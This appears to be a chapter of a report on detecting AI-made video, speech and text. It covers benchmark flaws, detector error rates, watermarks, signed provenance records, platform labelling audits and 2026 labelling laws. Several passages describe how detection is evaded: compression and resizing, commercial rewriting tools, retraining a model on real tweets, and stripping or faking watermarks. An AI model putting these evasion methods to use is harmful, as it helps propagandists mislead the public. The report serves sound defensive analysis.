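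The researchers then replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged. Skyra had been 49 percentage points better at catching fakes that ended at exactly 5.00 seconds than at catching other fakes. After the change, this gap shrank to 1.5 points, and Skyra's accuracy over the whole collection fell from 69% to 54%. Ending at exactly five seconds was correlated with the correct answer in the material Skyra's developers had released, so Skyra had probably learned to rely on the times.

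Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* that some test collections are easier than they look. They took a general-purpose video model not trained to detect fakes and added only a weighted sum of its outputs, which they trained on real videos and on fakes from one generator. The resulting detector averaged 88.5% AUROC over the 31 generators in a collection called AIGVDBench, where the best specialised detector had scored 89.8%. The older scores of six of the seven conventional detectors in the RA-Bench study came from tests on AIGVDBench fakes, so those scores were weak evidence of any special ability to detect fakes.

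The same result is mildly encouraging, because a program trained on one generator's fakes recognised those of most others. But its score ranged from 63% to 100% across generators, and an average doesn't show that the program would be nearly useless against some of them.

### Compression and resizing

Websites often shrink and compress what people upload. Halving a picture's width and height merges every block of four pixels into one pixel, so a pattern that repeats every two pixels disappears. Compression saves space mainly by storing the finest detail less precisely, and that detail contains many of the traces detectors need.

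Liang and colleagues simulated this treatment on 150 of their real clips and the matching fakes. Before the treatment, Skyra and a similar detector, BusterX++, caught an average of 46% of the fakes across five configurations. Converting the video to another format and back reduced this to 30%, and also halving the width and height reduced it to 8%. After the full simulation, which included further changes that clips undergo as people repost them, the detectors caught 1.4% of the fakes.

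False alarms also fell, from about 27% of the real clips to 7%, because the detectors now labeled nearly everything real. A platform that judged its detector by complaints about false alarms might think it had improved. The simulation may have been harsher than a particular platform's processing, and the performance of better detectors drops less. BitMind's image detector fell from 94% AUROC on original pictures to 86% after JPEG compression and 80% after shrinking.

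People who want to avoid detection can also alter a fake on purpose, and this can defeat detectors that do well on unaltered material.

### Commercial services and general-purpose models

Most of the detectors described so far were research programs. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 open-source detectors with five commercial services and seven general-purpose AI models. The test used 100 difficult images, including face swaps, stills from generated videos and genuine photographs with a small AI edit. Of these, 79 were fake and 21 were real, so labelling every image fake would be 79% accurate. The table gives some of the results.

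| System | Type | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always fake" rule | None | 79% | 100% | 21 of 21 |
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 96% | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 85% | 84% | 2 of 21 |
| Hive | Commercial | 45% | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 61% | 52% | 1 of 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | General-purpose | 71% | 90% | 21 of 21 |
| dima806 | Open-source | 81% | 100% | 19 of 21 |
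| DRCT | Open-source | 47% | 35% | 2 of 21 |

The dima806 detector has the third-highest accuracy of the 36 systems, but it behaves almost like a rule that labels everything fake. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore ranked the systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for such a rule and 1 for a perfect detector. The median score was 0.32 for commercial services, 0.20 for general-purpose models and 0.06 for open-source detectors.

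Commercial services did better as a group, but three of the five caught only 25–35% of the fakes. Deshmukh and colleagues partly blame badly chosen thresholds. Hive's AUROC was 90%, so it ranked fakes above real images well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more. This criticism is fair for a collection where most images are fake, but customers running a platform where nearly all uploads are genuine may want a strict threshold, which flags fewer real images.

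The 21 real images are too few to measure false positive rates well. A service that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to about 13%. For Neural Defend, which flagged three, the true rate could be from about 3% to 36%. Each system also had only one attempt, so small differences in rank mean little.

General-purpose models did no better on crisis footage. Liang and colleagues tested ten of them on equal numbers of real and fake clips, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about 63% accurate. GPT-5.5 judged more than 99% of the real clips to be real but caught only 3–4% of the fakes. A chatbot's statement that a video looks genuine is therefore poor evidence that it is, although newer models may do better.

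### Speech

Audio detectors work on the same principle but look for traces in the sound instead of the pixels. Pagon and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a general-purpose speech model's output for recordings from ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and fake speech. They tested it on newer fakes from 84 English speech generators. It caught 89% of the fakes on average, but its detection rate ranged from 39% for one generator to 100% for several others.

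This average is less impressive than it sounds because the newer collection has no real speech, so a program that labeled every recording fake would have scored 100%. The training data also contained almost nine fake recordings for every real one, which may have biased the classifier toward labeling voices fake. On the 2019 recordings, which do include real speech, similar classifiers mislabeled about 5% of the real recordings and about 5% of the fake ones.

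The test also provides little evidence of how well the classifier would detect telephone fraud. The classifier received sound with frequencies up to 8 kHz, but a traditional telephone line cuts off everything above about 3.4 kHz, including any traces of fakery in that range. Compression on a mobile network or an internet call removes more. Pagon and colleagues cite the SAFE Challenge, a competition in which audio detectors performed much worse on recordings that had been processed. The 2021 edition of ASVspoof sent speech over telephone networks, but its fakes came from generators of 2019 or earlier.

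Neither DF26 nor RA-Bench included sound, so their results don't apply to detectors that compare lip movements with speech. Those detectors now have to handle a new kind of fake, in which a single generator produces the picture and sound together.

### False alarms when most uploads are real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. The detector in the earlier example caught 90% of fakes at a 5% false positive rate, but because only 1% of the uploads were fake, just 15% of its flags were right. In general,

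$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{f\,d}{f\,d+(1-f)\,r}$$

where $f$ is the share of uploads that are fake, $d$ the share of fakes that the detector catches and $r$ the false positive rate. The table applies the formula to 10,000 uploads, of which 1% are fake, with error rates from that example and from the tests above.

| Detector | Fakes caught | False positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
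|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| The same with fewer false positives | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Neural Defend on VendorBench-100 | 99% | 14% | 99 | 1,414 | 7% |
| BitMind on video from Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 24% | 1% | 24 | 99 | 20% |
| Average of seven detectors on RA-Bench | 5% | 5% | 5 | 495 | 1% |

These collections are deliberately difficult, so a detector may do better on ordinary uploads. But the comparison shows why the false positive rate matters. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that an organisation could plausibly trust Neural Defend and Reality Defender without human review. At the error rates in their own test, it would wrongly flag about one in seven or one in ten genuine pictures, depending on the detector. The average result on RA-Bench is no better than flagging 5% of the videos at random.

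The same detector is much more useful on videos that have already been screened in some other way. Suppose fact-checkers run the detector from the first row on 10,000 videos that users have reported, and 20% of the videos are fake. It would flag 1,800 fake videos and 400 real ones, so 82% of its flags would be right.

### Detectors in use

TikTok's newest tool searches for particular people. The company announced it on 20 November for politicians and accounts with many followers, and is releasing it gradually, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). Users first prove their identity through an outside service. TikTok then notifies them of suspicious videos or accounts, which they can report to its safety staff (Kitson, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, 2026). A separate checker, open to everyone, recognises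 only hidden marks and file data from the apps of TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

In March 2026, YouTube extended a similar tool to a trial group of officials, candidates and journalists. YouTube requires a government identity document and a short selfie video, which it also uses to match faces. According to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026), people can ask YouTube to remove a match, but it may refuse because it allows parody and satire.

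These tools leave the hardest judgement to the person depicted, who is well placed to make it. A politician knows whether she gave a speech, so she can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, and the company doesn't have to delete anything because of a score alone. But the search works only for people who have enrolled, so it can't cover invented people such as the Ukrainian conscript who wept on camera. YouTube's tool also looks mainly for faces, so it would not have found the Slovak recording of Michal Šimečka, which showed no face.

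Human checkers still work alongside automatic detectors. CP24 notes that TikTok pays more than a dozen fact-checking organisations, including the news agency AFP, to verify videos. For these checkers, a detector's score is one clue among several. Liang and colleagues also recommend combining several detectors with other forensic tools.

Combining clues can help a lot if they are independent. In the example with 1% fakes, the odds that an upload is fake are 1 to 99 before any check. A flag multiplies these odds by 18, because the detector is 18 times as likely to flag a fake as a real item (90% against 5%). The odds become 18 to 99, a 15% chance that the upload is fake. A second independent clue of the same strength would raise the odds to 324 to 99, a 77% chance.

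Two detectors trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the second adds much less than an independent detector would. Clues from outside the file are more likely to be independent. They include an earlier copy of the footage, the history of the account that posted it, and a phone call like the one to the real Zyon Lewis.

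## Detecting machine-written text: limits in theory and results in tests

Text gives a detector much less evidence than a picture or a recording. A five-second video has millions of pixels, in which a generator can leave patterns that no camera produces. A typical social media post has about 40 tokens, and a person could have chosen every one of them. A model can write "No beds at the hospital again, and the minister is on holiday", and an angry nurse might type exactly the same sentence. Unless the model's developer has added a watermark, a detector can judge only whether the wording is more typical of models or of people.

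### Predictability and trained classifiers

Some detectors measure how predictable a passage is. Language models favour likely tokens, so another language model tends to find their text less surprising than human writing. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)^{-1/n}$$

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is 3.2. With probabilities of 0.05, 0.2, 0.01 and 0.1, the perplexity is 17.8, which is more typical of human writing. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) explains that the best probabilities to use are those of the model that wrote the text. Investigators rarely know which model that was, so they substitute a freely available one. The free detector Binoculars uses two such models and compares their predictions.

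Other developers train a classifier on labelled human and AI text, much as they would for images. The classifier can learn any difference between the two, including how often certain words appear. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" is 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human writing. But the style of AI text changes as models change, and classifiers trained on text from older models often do badly on text from newer ones.

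### A limit for single texts

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every detector. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text, which is the largest gap that any rule could achieve between the share of AI text it flags and the share of human text it flags. If the best possible rule flags 60% of AI text and 10% of human text, TV is 0.5. The limit is

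$$\text{AUROC}\le\frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

With a TV of 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.875. With a TV of 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595, hardly better than guessing. The limit is even tighter when false alarms must be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector could catch at most 51% of AI text with a TV of 0.5 and 11% with a TV of 0.1.

Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models get better at imitating people. Their proof is sound, but the evidence for this prediction is limited. It comes from an artificial language and four sizes of GPT-2, because nobody can measure TV directly for real text. The prediction also assumes that developers want their models to write like a typical person, but they train chatbots to write answers that raters prefer.

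Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit applies to a single sample. Several samples from the same source can be easy to classify together even if each is nearly impossible to classify alone. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text, so halving TV requires about four times as many.

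Suppose a poor detector flags 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts. A single flag is weak evidence that a post is AI-written. But if an investigator ran the detector on 100 posts from each account and picked out accounts with more than 50 flags, they would catch about 97% of AI accounts and wrongly pick out about 2% of human ones. This favours judging accounts over single posts, which a platform can do because it has an account's whole history, whereas a teacher usually has only one essay to judge.

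Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea with a simple classifier, whose AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. Under standard assumptions, a second passage with equally strong, independent evidence would raise the AUROC only to about 81%, so something else in the set-up probably helped.

The calculation for 100 posts also assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. If a person's style resembles a model's, the detector will wrongly flag post after post, and more posts will make the false accusation look more certain.

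### The false accusations of 2023

Early detectors often mistook the work of people writing in a second language for machine-written text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays but, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the 91 TOEFL essays. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and only two essays were flagged by none.

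The likely cause is that people with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words. The two groups of writers also differed in age and task, but a further experiment supports the explanation. The detectors flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified their vocabulary, and fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched theirs, even though AI had now edited those essays.

OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that the company's own detector caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. The detector was very unreliable on texts below 1,000 characters, which include most social media posts. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023, after less than six months, because of its low accuracy.

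### Long texts in recent tests

Detectors have since become far better at judging long, unedited texts. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 on 36,427 documents averaging 751 words. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts that the researchers were confident people had written, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Pangram's result is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.03%. One of the researchers works at Pangram, though the study's main finding is that a chatbot can now match the company's product.

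A gap of 97 percentage points means that TV is at least 0.97 for this kind of text. The theoretical limit therefore hardly matters for detecting long chatbot prose at present, though this may change with future models.

Three other tests included the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human-written passages, from restaurant reviews to novels, with AI counterparts. The research group Epoch AI used 495 passages of about 500 words by well-known writers and scientists. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 642 abstracts of academic papers. The last column of the table covers text that a commercial rewriting tool had altered or, in Epoch AI's test, text that a model wrote in imitation of a particular author.

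| Test | Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Disguised AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% | 1–3% | Few |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0–3% | About half or more |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 3% | 97–99% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 0% | 15–16% | 96% |

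Both detectors rarely flagged human writing as machine-written, but their ability to catch disguised text varied greatly. Pangram withstood one rewriting tool in 2025 and failed almost completely against another in 2026, so a detector that resists one tool may not resist the next. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts still made sense, and a garbled abstract would be of little use to someone trying to cheat. In Epoch AI's test, each detector missed about a quarter of the imitated scientific writing. A third detector, Originality.ai, wrongly flagged 4% of the human passages, mostly fiction.

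Low false positive rates for published authors don't rule out bias. Karr and colleagues warn that false accusations could harm multilingual writers most, but they did not test groups of such writers.

### Short posts

A detector's score is less stable for short texts, just as ten coin tosses produce 70% heads far more often than a thousand do. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) measured this with three free detectors. The table gives the results for the best one, Binoculars. The middle column uses one threshold for all lengths, chosen to flag 5% of 200-token human passages. The last column uses a threshold reset for each length to flag about 5% of human text.

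| Length in tokens | Human text flagged, one threshold | AI text caught, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 11% |
| 30 | 22% | 16% |
| 50 | 17% | 22% |
| 100 | 19% | 29% |
| 200 | 7% | 59% |

Resetting the threshold prevents the extra false alarms, but the detector then misses about four fifths of AI posts of ordinary length. Janga and Zhan propose a third verdict, "not enough text". The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of text. Using a single threshold for 50-token passages, another of the detectors flagged 13% of human text from Wikipedia but less than 1% of that from news reports.

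Commercial detectors do better. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's false positive rate on passages under 50 words was at most 2.5% in any genre, though they had only 160 human-written passages that short.

Propagandists can also use a model that writes less like a chatbot. Dawkins and colleagues generated posts on 11 disputed topics, such as Brexit and abortion. GPTZero distinguished the standard GPT-4o's posts from human ones with about 95% accuracy. After the researchers retrained GPT-4o on real tweets, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49%, about the same as guessing. People did little better, at 54%.

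A classifier trained on posts from the retrained model itself was right 72% of the time, so some traces of machine writing remained. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection isn't feasible without such posts, which an investigator would rarely have, but this seems too pessimistic for whole accounts. In their tests, classifiers trained on posts from other retrained models were still right 60–69% of the time, which is weak evidence about one post but could be useful across a hundred from the same account. However, the researchers had retrained all these models on the same collection of tweets, so a real propagandist's model might be harder to detect.

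### Edited text

Many texts are partly human-written and partly AI-written, and detectors classify them differently. Karr and colleagues had a model improve the prose of abstracts from 2013–2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%. The researchers argue that detectors penalize honest editing, but they had asked the model for a rewrite, not just corrected grammar. A flag could therefore correctly indicate that a model chose the words and still be a poor reason to accuse the author of cheating.

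Pangram also flagged 15% of unaltered abstracts from 2023–2025, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Some of the writers probably used AI, so these flags aren't necessarily false positives. Pangram flagged 27% of the theology abstracts and 2% of the chemistry ones, which could reflect different habits of AI use or a bias in the detector against wordier subjects.

Some detectors have a "mixed" verdict for such cases, but this verdict is less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed and less confident verdicts as AI use.

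When a person rewrites a machine's story in their own words, detectors mostly classify the prose, correctly, as human. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately where the ideas came from. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI ideas behind human prose 98% of the time, compared with 30–80% for the other leading commercial models.

### What investigators use instead

Investigators of propaganda usually start with something other than a detector's score. Leaked instructions, like those on DCWeekly and its successors, are much stronger evidence, and repeated phrasing can link accounts. Searching for simple repetition can still catch careless operators who publish near-copies, so *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) goes too far in calling the method obsolete. But because models can vary the wording, investigators increasingly have to compare the facts, quotations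 and order of argument instead of exact sentences.

The same survey describes software that looks for a sudden change of style in an account's posts, which may mean that somebody has sold or automated the account. An honest user who starts writing with a chatbot would produce a similar change. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) directly applies the argument for using many samples. It runs two text detectors on all of a user's posts and combines the average score, the spread of scores and the share of high scores with data on the user's behaviour. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) similarly judges a website from many of its pages.

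Posting times are useful because they don't depend on the wording. Two unrelated people who each post ten times during a 16-hour day would post in the same minute about once in ten days. If 50 accounts post in the same minute every morning, they probably share a schedule or an operator. But breaking news also makes strangers post at the same time, and enthusiastic users can look like bots. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) therefore recommends testing bot detectors against very active honest users, because a random sample of users makes the task too easy.

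If the operator used a monitored service, the provider's logs are the best evidence that a particular model wrote a text. A match still needs interpretation, because the logs would also contain a similar text if a student had asked a chatbot to polish her own essay.

### What a positive result can justify

The strength of a positive result depends mostly on the length of the text. If one text in 100 is AI-written, a Pangram flag on a long English text would be right about 97% of the time, based on the rates Desai and colleagues measured and a false positive rate of 0.03%. On the same basis, a Binoculars flag on a 50-token post would be right about 4% of the time. The long-text result could justify asking a student for drafts or looking more closely at a website, but the short-text result alone doesn't justify any action against the person who posted the text.

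Even when a detector is right, its result shows only that a model generated the wording. The author may have used the model to translate her own accurate account of a flood. Dawkins and colleagues stress that this kind of help is valuable to people who aren't fluent in a language, and that detection should aim to prevent a specific harm. Most people who write with AI use it for ordinary tasks such as drafting a letter. To show deception, an investigator still needs evidence of a false claim, an invented author or a hidden sponsor.

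A negative result doesn't rule out deception either. If people wrote the articles that the International Burke Institute plagiarised, a perfect detector would have labelled them all as human-written.

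## Watermarks, signed origin records and labels in practice

Detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, and those traces change with each new model. A developer can instead have its model add a mark, which gives checkers a known signal to look for. Cameras and editing programs can also attach signed records to genuine pictures, and a platform that finds a mark or a record can show its users a label. These methods all depend on cooperation, which people who want to deceive have the least reason to give.

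### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. In a simple scheme called KGW, after its inventors' initials, software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The division looks random and changes from token to token, so no word is always green. The software makes the green tokens somewhat more likely, and the model then picks a token as usual.

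Suppose "big" and "large" each have a 50% chance of coming next, and only "large" is green. If the software doubles the weight of green tokens, the chance of "large" rises to 67%. When only one word fits, the odds barely change. A red token with a 99% chance drops only to 98%. The text therefore reads normally, but a passage with few free choices, such as a list of names, can carry only a weak watermark.

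To check a text, someone with the key repeats the division for each token and counts the green ones. The test compares that count with what chance would produce:

$$z=\frac{G-gT}{\sqrt{T\,g\,(1-g)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $G$ the number of green ones and $g$ the green share of the vocabulary. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green tokens. A text with 130 has a $z$ of 30/√50, or about 4.2. About one in 80,000 unmarked texts of this length would have 130 or more green tokens.

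Developers of ordinary detectors have to measure the false positive rate on human writing, and it can be much higher for some groups, as it was for the TOEFL essays. Developers of watermark detectors can calculate the rate in advance, and it doesn't depend on the writer's vocabulary. The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, so a checker should count a repeated phrase only once.

Watermarks remain hard to detect in short texts. If 65% of the tokens are green, $z$ is 0.3 × √T, which is only 1.9 for a 40-token post. About 4% of unmarked posts would score that high by chance. Combining five such posts from one account gives 200 tokens and brings $z$ back to 4.2, so watermarks, like detectors, work better on whole accounts than on single posts.

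Rewording also weakens the signal. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, rates KGW as fragile against rewording and the text version of Google's SynthID watermark as moderately robust, but the latter needs long texts.

### Watermarks in pictures and sound

A picture has millions of pixels that can carry a signal. The image version of SynthID uses one neural network to add a faint pattern and another to find it. Developers can train such a pair by resizing and compressing pictures after the first network marks them and before the second checks them, so that the pattern survives ordinary handling. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that SynthID's detection rate for images stays above 99% after common edits. That is far better than most detectors do on unmarked fakes, but the figure covers routine changes rather than deliberate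 attacks, and the survey's comparison of watermarks doesn't include false positives.

Other schemes add the mark at different points. Tree-Ring places a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, while Stable Signature retrains the part of the generator that produces the final picture. With some marks, a detector can tell only whether the mark is present, but a StegaStamp mark carries about 100 bits, enough for an identification number, and survives printing and photographing.

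For audio, SynthID changes the sound wave itself, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. In a video, it marks the frames and the soundtrack separately. Google's checker can therefore report, for example, a watermark in the sound between the tenth and twentieth seconds and none in the pictures. This could help expose a genuine video to which someone has added a few sentences of generated speech.

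Google announced in *SynthID Detector* in 2025 that it had marked over 10 billion items of all kinds. By May 2026 it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio, as Tarre (2026) reports in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*. Anyone can now check a file in Google's Gemini chatbot, its search engine or its Chrome browser.

A positive result is strong evidence that a participating tool generated or altered the item, but a negative result provides little information because the item may come from a generator that uses another watermark or none. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, looked for detection tools from 13 AI companies. It found them for only six and fooled all but one of those tools.

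### Signed records of origin

A provenance record travels with a file and describes its history. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its records are called Content Credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as sets of signed statements about where a file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved.

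To make a record, the camera or program calculates a fingerprint of the content, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes. It joins the fingerprint to the statements and signs the result with a secret key. A certificate shows whose key it is, much like the certificate for a secure website. Anyone can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the file.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the key vouched for the signed statements and that nobody has altered the signed content since, but not that the statements are true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, distinguishes a file's history from whether it truthfully represents an event. For example, a camera would sign a photograph of two actors staging an arrest.

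Signed origin records can still help expose deception that involves no AI, which AI detectors cannot catch. For example, a signed date on an old flood photograph would show that it isn't a picture of last night's storm.

A missing origin record does not show that an item is fake, because most genuine pictures have none. The first consumer camera to support the standard, a Leica, came out only in October 2023. Suppose 5% of genuine uploads and none of the fakes carry a record. Among 10,000 uploads with 100 fakes, the 9,505 without a record would include all 100 fakes and 9,405 genuine items. Fakes would make up 1.05% of the uploads without a record, compared with 1% of all uploads.

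*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a missing record could become a reason for suspicion only if nearly all content, genuine or synthetic, carried one. That would require cameras, editing programs and platforms everywhere to preserve the data. Treating a missing record as suspicious would also put honest people with old equipment under suspicion.

### What platforms do with the marks

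Researchers and journalists have tested platforms by uploading AI-made files and looking for labels. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) used one clip from OpenAI's Sora. Indicator ran larger tests in October 2025 and March 2026. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten popular tools that September.

| Audit | Uploads | Result |
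|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One platform labelled it |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% labelled |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 items on five platforms | 14% labelled on Instagram, 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on four platforms | 61% labelled |

The audits used different tools and platforms, so the rise from 33% to 61% is not a reliable measure of progress. But Instagram seems to have improved. In March it labelled 15 of 105 images from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and in September it labelled all five files from those companies' tools.

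In many cases, platforms failed to label files that carried marks. In September, 15 of the 17 files had machine-readable marks. The platforms labelled all seven uploads of files from Google's Gemini. OpenAI's files had the same kinds of mark, including SynthID, but TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the three they received. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, found one cause in the March results. Meta's image tool wrote its mark in a metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently did not read.

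Platforms also remove marks. All eight platforms in the Washington Post's test stripped the Content Credentials from the video. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find those companies' marks. Signed records hold much more information than watermarks but are easier to lose, which is a good reason to use both.

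Uploads by researchers are a favourable test because nobody has tried to hide anything. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 public posts found with search terms such as "flood" and "war". They identified 43 deepfakes in the EU's broad sense, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few deepfakes, the true rate could be between about 20% and 50%. The researchers counted only items with clear visual signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Deepfakes in their wider sample had a median of 160,000 views.

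Viewers may miss even a correct label. About 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open.

### What labels do to viewers

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which warning labels raised people's recognition of AI videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. The 21.6% figure apparently comes from *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023), but the 10.7% figure does not appear in that paper's published results. The researchers showed people in the UK four real clips of the actor Tom Cruise and one deepfake. Of the 365 participants told beforehand that at least one clip was fake, 21.6% picked only the deepfake.

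This is a strict test, because someone who judges each clip with 65% accuracy would get all five right only about 12% of the time. Another 45% of participants picked more than one clip, and some of them presumably included the deepfake. More importantly, the warning did not identify which clip was fake, whereas a label on the deepfake would have. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how well such labels work.

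Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested labels on individual images. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had really happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Both labels lowered belief by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no detectable difference between them.

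The experiment also tested a common worry, that people who see labels on some fakes will assume everything else is real. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019. The increase was clearest for genuine photographs (0.024), where more belief is desirable. For unlabelled AI images, it was 0.011 and not statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't establish that labels make the remaining fakes more credible, but it was too small to rule that out.

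Taken at face value, these results support labelling even when many fakes escape it. If belief in unlabelled fakes rises by between 0.011 and 0.019, labels reduce average belief in fakes once they cover more than about 11–17% of them. However, the side effect could grow as people learn to rely on labels, which participants in a ten-minute survey had no time to do.

Labels can also mislead people about what is true. The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 participants in which an AI label made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible. "AI-generated" describes how a post was made, and readers have to guess what that implies about its accuracy. By contrast, many of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants accepted that a confession was fake but still held it against the speaker.

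### What the law requires in December 2026

Several governments have turned voluntary marking into a duty. The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

| Law | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Developers put machine-readable marks in generated content; professional users visibly disclose deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026, with four extra months for systems already on the market |
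| China's labelling rules | Visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-made text, images, audio and video | Since September 2025 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large developers put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free checking tool | Since August 2026; platforms' duties start in January 2027 |

The EU's extra time for developers of older systems ran out on 2 December, so no published audit yet shows how well they comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. The disclosure duty does not cover people acting in a purely personal capacity, which Rijsbosch and colleagues note could exempt a large share of social media users.

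Article 50 also places no duties on platforms. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and public debate, and it lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. It does not specify what a label should look like or how a platform should find deepfakes.

China's rules go further because they cover text and penalise both removing a label and wrongly labelling human work as AI-made. California's law will require platforms to show users the origin data they find in a file. The amendment that created this duty sets a start date later than 2026, the year The Washington Post expected. New York has a narrower law on advertising (Rijo, 2026, *AI disclosure label*).

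### Unmarked content and exposed witnesses

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls whether the software adds a mark, regardless of the developer's legal obligations. If Insikt Group is right that Storm-1516 runs its own versions of Llama, the operation can publish unmarked articles indefinitely. Some commercial tools also omit marks. In 2025, according to The Washington Post, the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. Deshmukh and colleagues observe that marking doesn't help identify the enormous amount of unmarked content already in circulation, so detectors are still needed.

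Bengio and colleagues warn that skilled people can remove watermarks or deceive the software that reads them. A false mark could be as harmful as a missing one, because a politician could more easily dismiss a genuine recording if the software flagged it as AI-made. Marks are therefore most useful against careless deceivers and for ordinary users who post AI pictures without thinking to say so. Both groups are large, and the prompts and refusal messages accidentally left in propaganda suggest that many deceivers are careless.

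More detailed records also carry a risk for honest people. A signed record may include the time and the camera model, and could include a place or a name. An editor would value these details in a video of police beating a protester, but the police could use them to find the person who filmed it. Even without a name, a certificate unique to one camera could link that video to others by the same person. Leaving these details out protects the witness but makes the record less useful as evidence.

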